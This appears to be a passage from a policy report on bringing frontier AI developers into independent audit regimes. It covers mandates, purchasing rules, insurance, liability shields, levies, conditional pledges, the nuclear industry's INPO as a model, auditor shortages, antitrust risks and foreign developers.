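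The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of these might turn out to be lawful on a closer look, and 32 companies are too few to give a reliable rate for the city. Still, the difference suggests that much of the low compliance came from weak enforcement, and that employers had little reason to fear a penalty.

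Frontier AI should be easier to police in one respect, because a regulator has to watch perhaps one or two dozen companies instead of thousands of employers. The Illinois law also has clearer tests for who is covered than New York City's. Revenue is fairly easy to check, but developers often keep secret how much computing a model required. If a company does not appear on the Illinois list, the public may again be unable to tell whether it is breaking the law or is below the threshold. The attorney general could ask the company without waiting for a complaint, or start from outside estimates of the computing its models required.

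### Regimes and gaps

| Regime | Who is inside | Who is outside | What outsiders check | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | Amazon, Microsoft, Safe Superintelligence, foreign developers | Whether a company's own controls work; no definition of a qualified auditor | No set penalty |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Developers below either threshold | Compliance with the law and the company's own framework; auditor must be competent and have no financial interest | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
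| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors | Developers, which need not accept audits | Standards still to come; only registered auditors may work | Nothing for a developer; an unregistered auditor may not audit |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | All developers and auditors | Nothing yet; a commission is studying licences | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act, pending | The largest AI companies, if it passes | Smaller developers | Models, by independent auditors | Nothing unless it becomes law |
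| EU code, safety chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Meta, Nvidia and the leading Chinese developers, as of August 2025 | Models, by qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | No penalty for not signing; the AI Act still applies |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | Research and testing before a model reaches the market | No automatic outside audit; the Commission can evaluate models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaking the Act |
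| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers whose hiring tools meet the definition | Employers that decide their tools do not | Bias by race and sex, by an independent auditor | Up to $1,500 a day, with weak enforcement so far |

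## Ways to bring the remaining firms in, and their drawbacks

Developers stay outside audit regimes for different reasons, so a measure that brings in one firm may have no effect on another. A firm may want to save money, be waiting for its rivals to join, be sure that its models are safe, or be out of the law's reach.

| Measure | How it works | Hold-outs it reaches best | Hold-outs it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
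| Legal mandate | Makes refusing an audit illegal above a threshold | Overconfident firms and firms with few customers | Firms below the threshold or abroad |
| Purchasing rule | Reserves government contracts for audited firms | Firms that sell to governments | Firms that don't |
| Insurance requirement | Obliges firms to buy cover from an insurer that wants an audit | Firms that underestimate rare disasters | Firms abroad, and firms that may insure themselves |
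| Liability protection | Shields audited firms from some lawsuits | Rich firms with much to lose in court | Firms too poor to pay damages anyway |
| Shared fund or levy | Collects money for audits from every firm | Firms put off by fees | Firms put off by delay, leaks or bad publicity |
| Conditional pledge | Takes effect only once enough rivals join | Firms willing to join if others do | Free-riders and firms that see no danger |

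### Legal mandates

A mandate can reach a developer that rewards would do little to persuade because it has no customers to please and sees no danger in its own models. Brundage and colleagues describe mandates as a hedge in case market pressure is too weak, but warn that they could burden innovators without improving safety much.

An audit mandate misses firms below its threshold, and a sharp threshold gives firms a reason to stay just under it. Suppose a law requires a $5 million audit of every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and half of each extra dollar of revenue is profit. A developer would need $510 million in revenue to make as much profit after the audit as it would at $500 million without one, so a developer that expected to reach $505 million might delay some sales until the next year.

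Lawmakers can soften this effect by increasing a firm's duties in steps. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act with three categories of developer. That version required any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports and report incidents, and it put "large" developers in a separate category. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could also require deeper audits at higher thresholds.

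A mandate also has to specify what auditors should check. If they check only whether a company follows its own policy, the company can pass by promising little. Brundage and colleagues mention proposals for governments to set a maximum level of risk and let private bodies find efficient ways to stay below it. A maximum would close the loophole only if auditors could measure the risk well, which they often can't yet.

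### Government purchasing

Governments can refuse to buy AI services from developers that have not passed an audit. Brundage and colleagues call this a possible middle ground between an industry-wide mandate and doing nothing. The rule could specify the depth of the audit, the risks it covers and the accreditation the auditor needs.

Based on the earlier figures, a large developer would need an extra $30 million a year in government sales to cover the cost of a basic audit, and $220 million to cover a strict one. Purchasing rules are therefore more likely to persuade firms to accept basic audits than strict ones, unless the contracts are very large.

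Government purchasing rules also miss developers that sell nothing to governments, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that any purchasing policy could fully address the risk. A broader rule could cover contractors that build products on another company's model, which would put pressure on some developers that never deal with the government directly.

### Insurance requirements

A law could require frontier developers to carry insurance against catastrophes, and insurers could then demand an audit before offering cover. Trout prefers a requirement limited to a few major developers and to the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude, and thinks a broad one that firms could meet with shallow cover would work badly. The law would also stop developers from relying on insurers they own, because a developer insured that way would have no outsider to satisfy.

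Ideally, the insurer in this proposal would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want the others inspected. Suppose six developers share losses equally, an accident costs $3 billion, and a deep audit cuts a careless member's yearly chance of an accident from 15% to 3%. Each member's share of an accident is $500 million, so the audit saves each of them 12% of that, or $60 million a year on average. The careless member would refuse if the audit cost it $110 million, but the other five would together save $300 million a year and could make the audit a condition of cover.

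This works only for losses that the insurance covers. If the mutual's policies paid at most $3 billion, it would have no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $3 billion one. Insurers would also have to guess the chance of accidents that have never happened, and members might agree to guess low to keep their premiums down.

### Liability protection in return for audits

Some developers fear that an audit will create evidence for a future lawsuit. Lawmakers could reduce that fear by protecting audited firms from some claims. This protection would appeal most to rich companies, because a firm that could not pay large damages has less to gain from it.

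Protection from liability can also make a company less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $10 million a year and lowers its expected damages by $30 million, so the developer has good reason to install it. If a cheap audit then protects the developer from 80% of all damages, the safeguard saves only $6 million. The developer now has a financial reason to remove the safeguard, which would leave the public less safe even though more firms were being audited.

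A liability shield could require little of developers. Tech Jack Solutions describes a version of a state bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers who had published safety protocols and not acted recklessly. It would not require any independent check that the protocols were adequate. Anthropic's representatives reportedly called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on OpenAI's June blueprint, treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, as the backstop for a developer's other duties.

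Brundage and colleagues accept that a narrow liability shield might be justified. They think the case is strongest when a user deliberately misuses a model in a way that the developer could not plausibly have prevented, even by following best practice. A narrow shield would encourage less carelessness, but it would also give firms less reason to accept an audit.

### Paying for audits together

If every developer has to contribute to a fund for audits, a firm saves no fees by refusing to be audited. A fund can also stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors, an arrangement that gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

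American companies already pay a levy for the oversight of their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from an annual fee on public companies and broker-dealers, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. The fee totals $306.0 million for 2026, including $280.3 million from companies that issue securities (Ho, 2026, *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*).

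This levy pays for the overseer, not the audits. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors, so they can prefer lenient ones, although the PCAOB may discipline an auditor whose work is poor. The levy doesn't fully protect the overseer's income either. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the budget and the fee each year, according to its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), and the 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the previous one.

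Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation. An AI levy could also pay the auditors, with an independent body assigning them to developers. This would shift some of the cost from small firms to large ones. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in revenue needs a $15 million audit and one with $200 million needs a $5 million audit. If both pay the same share of revenue into a fund that covers the two audits, the large firm pays $19.9 million and the small one $100,000. The cost falls from 2.5% to 0.05% of the small firm's revenue and rises from about 0.04% to 0.05% of the large firm's.

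But a levy covers only the fees for an audit. In the original six-firm example, an audit cost a firm 10 and brought it 5. If fees make up 4 of the 10 and every firm has already paid them through the levy, accepting the audit still costs a firm 6 in delay, staff time and legal risk. That is more than the 5 it gains, so the firm would still be better off refusing, and the levy might need to be paired with a mandate. A voluntary fund would be weaker than a levy, because firms could free-ride on it as they can on audits.

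### Pledges that depend on rivals

A developer that fears being the only careful firm could promise to accept audits once enough of its rivals have done the same. In an essay quoted in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic similarly says it expects that it would slow down or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too.

Firms that would rather free-ride need a binding contract, and the number of signatures required to bring it into force matters a great deal. If the contract in the original six-firm example takes effect only if all six sign, any one firm can block it or hold out for a payment.

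If the contract needs only four signatures, no single firm can block it. Each of the four signatories gains 4 and would get nothing if it backed out, because the contract would then fail. But the two firms outside gain 12 each, so every firm would rather be one of them. A low threshold makes an agreement easier to start but leaves more firms outside, and those may be the firms that most need an audit.

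A conditional pledge is most useful among the leading companies that already accept some scrutiny, since it could let them agree to deeper audits without fear of acting alone. No threshold for the pledge would persuade a developer that sees no danger in its own work and doesn't care about the industry's reputation.

### How the nuclear industry got everyone to join

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body that inspects nuclear plants in the United States. Every organisation directly responsible for operating or building a commercial plant there had been a member since INPO began, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

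The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) without legislation in 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. According to an account published by the National Academies, a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association, recommended a long-term body to improve how companies ran their plants. GAO reports that a presidential commission also urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence".

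#### How the inspections work

INPO and the plant operators jointly write standards, which often go beyond the legal minimum. Teams that include engineers from other companies then visit each plant, and its operator receives a written report and a numerical score. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits. INPO's 2007 budget was $81.6 million, or about $3 million for each of its 27 members, whose dues supplied most of it.

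If an operator ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the operator's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. It had never had to do this by 2007, probably because suspension would make it hard for a company to get insurance. INPO lets the industry's collective insurer read its reports, and a plant's score affects its premiums, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The commentator Devanney calls membership voluntary only "in theory", because a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

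INPO also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which enforces federal law and oversees every licensed operator. INPO keeps its findings about individual plants confidential, but if it learns of a defect that the law requires an operator to report, it has to make sure the regulator hears of it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission considered a body like INPO for the oil industry. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

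Every operator joined INPO, but according to the CSIS presentation, some challenged it in its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. The industry's safety record then improved. A typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most had none by 2007. Accidents among staff fell to a seventh of their earlier rate. INPO's inspections may have contributed a lot to this, but the figures come from INPO itself, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. There were also no non-members to compare the operators with.

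#### What AI lacks

AI developers have no collective insurer that could deny coverage to firms that don't join an audit body. They do not need a federal licence to train a model, and no law makes them share the cost of one another's accidents as nuclear operators must. A developer that left a voluntary audit body would therefore lose much less than a nuclear company that left the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

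AI developers also compete more directly than power companies did when INPO began. Most American power companies then served separate regions, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant learned little that would help win its customers. An OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic might learn how to build a better product. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, but AI developers would find it harder to trust such a promise.

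Nuclear operators could also agree on simple measures of performance, such as emergency shutdowns and radiation doses. AI has no equally good measure of how close a company has come to a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum is perhaps the closest thing AI has to INPO, but many developers do not belong to it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) notes that SpaceX's AI division and all start-ups and smaller companies were not members in August.

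A new law could supply some of what is missing, for example by requiring a mutual insurer or a licence. INPO's history supports combining peer inspection with insurance and regulation, but it is much weaker evidence that a shared interest in safety would lead all AI developers to join a voluntary body. Even a successful copy of INPO would have a serious drawback, because INPO keeps its reports confidential, which leaves customers and the public no way to judge a particular company.

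### Whether mandates protect large firms from competition

Large developers can afford audits more easily than small ones, so mandatory audits might protect them from new competitors. The suspicion that they want such protection already affects American policy. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports the administration's view of the large developers' request for an antitrust exemption.

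Lawmakers can reduce the cost of auditing for small firms by exempting developers with weak models, requiring lighter audits of small firms, or collecting a levy based on revenue. The cost is also a smaller share of what a young developer spends on computing than of its revenue.

Large firms could also benefit by helping to write the standards. If auditors expect every developer to have the same committees and documents as the leading companies, a start-up with a simpler but equally safe approach might fail the audit. Standards that specify the result a company must achieve leave more room for new methods, but auditors find them harder to apply consistently. Brundage and colleagues want the board of the overseeing body to include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, which would make it harder for large companies to shape the rules.

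### Light audits for all or deep audits for a few

If a law requires every firm to be audited, lawmakers may make the audits easy enough for every firm to pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites New York City's law on auditing hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

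Deep audits of a few firms may do more good than light audits of many, if regulators choose the right firms. In the risk example, five of the six developers have a 4% yearly chance of a serious incident, and a careless sixth has a 15% chance. Suppose a light audit removes a quarter of a firm's risk, while a deep one removes three-quarters and costs three times as much. A regulator can pay for the equivalent of nine light audits.

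| Audits | Yearly chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|
| None | 30.7% |
| Deep audits of three ordinary firms | 24.0% |
| Light audits of all six | 23.8% |
| Light audits of all six, then a deep audit of an ordinary firm | 22.2% |
| Light audits of all six, then a deep audit of the careless firm | 17.3% |
| Deep audits of three firms, including the careless one | 16.5% |

Auditing three firms deeply works best only if the regulator knows which firm is careless. If it picks three that don't include that firm, the result is slightly worse than lightly auditing every firm, which would use only two-thirds of the budget. Lightly auditing every firm and then following up on the most worrying result is nearly as good as perfect targeting. Even if the follow-up goes to the wrong firm, this approach does better than three misplaced deep audits.

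This is a reason to give every frontier developer a basic audit and to audit more deeply where the danger seems greatest. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend follow a similar pattern. But a careless developer that hides its problems may look fine in an AAL-1 audit, so having highly capable models should be enough to trigger a deeper audit, and regulators could pick some of the other firms at random for one too.

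### The shortage of auditors

A sudden mandate could create more demand for audits than qualified auditors can meet. Suppose 20 relevant developers are each audited once a year, and that a light audit takes four people one month and a deep one takes ten people four months. Light audits for all would require about 7 person-years of work annually, and deep audits for all about 67. If the five leading developers had deep audits and the other 15 had light ones, the total would be about 22.

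Brundage and colleagues warn that asking for more audits than the market can supply encourages auditors to cut corners. Careful auditors could also lose work to careless ones. In the Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would prevent this. Auditors benefit from rules that exclude cheap competitors, but the lenient-auditor example shows that the concern is reasonable.

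Many of the people who know enough to audit a frontier developer used to work for one and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees of AI companies do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. They also suggest training academic researchers and protecting auditors from some lawsuits. Without that protection, an auditor might turn down the riskiest developers, because one lawsuit could cost far more than the fee. Brundage and colleagues would limit the protection to auditors who follow best practice, and would not let both the auditor and the developer escape liability for the same harm.

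Governments could also do some of the auditing themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that a government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. That seems sensible for so few companies, but the government would need enough staff to finish its assessments on time. Under the plan the institute was discussing, a developer could release its model if the government's evaluators missed their deadline.

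More auditors would not solve the whole problem. Krywko observes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A mandate could start with the checks auditors can already do well and add others as the methods improve.

### Antitrust law

Competitors that make promises to one another may break antitrust law, even if they mean to improve safety. American courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition. But courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal without considering the reasons for it.

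On 18 September 2026, four AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They claim that the companies agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They point mainly to 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with it. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation.

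The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay may not count as one. The suit also concerns a slowdown rather than audits. A joint promise to accept inspections is less likely to break the law, because it does not by itself stop anyone from selling anything. The legal risk rises if the companies also agree that a firm must stop work when it fails an audit, or that its rivals must stop too.

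Felstead describes a similar range of legal risk for pauses. A company that decides by itself to pause raises little concern, while a formal agreement among companies to pause could be illegal whatever its purpose. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor that can order pauses are easier to defend but still risky. The details that would make an agreement effective, such as monitoring and penalties for leaving, would also help a plaintiff prove that it existed.

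Fear of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if the companies would win. In testimony quoted in Just Security's article, Chris Meserole, who leads the Frontier Model Forum, said antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter the copying of their models. Companies may also use antitrust law as an excuse not to cooperate. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the companies did not need to wait for one before starting.

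#### Guidance or an exemption

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, and many thought government guidance would help. The Chamber, a business group, had asked them in November about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI abilities. One expert warned of a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that reduced competition. Another suggested that a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under existing law, an approach closer to what joint audits would need. The Chamber chose the experts, so this was not a representative poll.

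Guidance from federal agencies would give only limited protection. Just Security's article points out that it does not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Private subscribers brought the September suit, so guidance could not have prevented it.

A bipartisan bill introduced in July would give companies a defence in court if they could prove that they had cooperated in good faith and only to reduce certain serious AI risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department before coordinating a delay. A summary of the bill from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists testing among the kinds of cooperation that legal uncertainty now discourages, so the bill might protect some joint work on audits. The article in Just Security, written by people who had advised the sponsors, supports the bill.

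Political support for an antitrust exemption looks weak. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports one attempt to pass an exemption, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

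A legal mandate would largely avoid the antitrust problem that conditional pledges face, because companies that obey the same law are not conspiring. Companies that want their rivals audited therefore have a reason to lobby for a mandate.

### Developers in other countries

An American mandate can't easily force a Chinese developer to open its offices to auditors. But a government can make an audit a condition of selling in its market, as it already does with safety tests for many imported products. A developer that earns $100 million a year in profit from American customers would probably accept a $15 million audit to keep them.

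A government has little direct power over a developer that gives its models away, because anyone can copy published weights and the developer may earn nothing in the country that wants the audit. The government could instead stop cloud companies from hosting unaudited models, or require banks and hospitals to use audited ones. Such rules would reduce ordinary use of unaudited models and might persuade a developer that wants foreign business customers to accept an audit. They would not stop a criminal from running the model privately, and they would take a cheap tool away from honest users.

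A foreign developer might also refuse an audit because it fears that the auditor will pass its secrets to a rival government. A mutual recognition agreement could help. Each side would accept audits by the other's approved auditors, so a Chinese developer could use a Chinese auditor and still sell in Europe. Companies also wouldn't need several audits of the same model.

If countries recognise each other's audits, developers might choose the country with the most lenient auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest an overseeing body whose standards several governments endorse and whose board members they can appoint and remove. They also suggest checking an auditor's work by having a second auditor repeat the audit with the same access. Countries that recognise each other's audits could do this for a small random sample. France and Germany might agree to this fairly easily, but the United States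 and China would first have to trust each other's inspectors with some of their most valuable technology.
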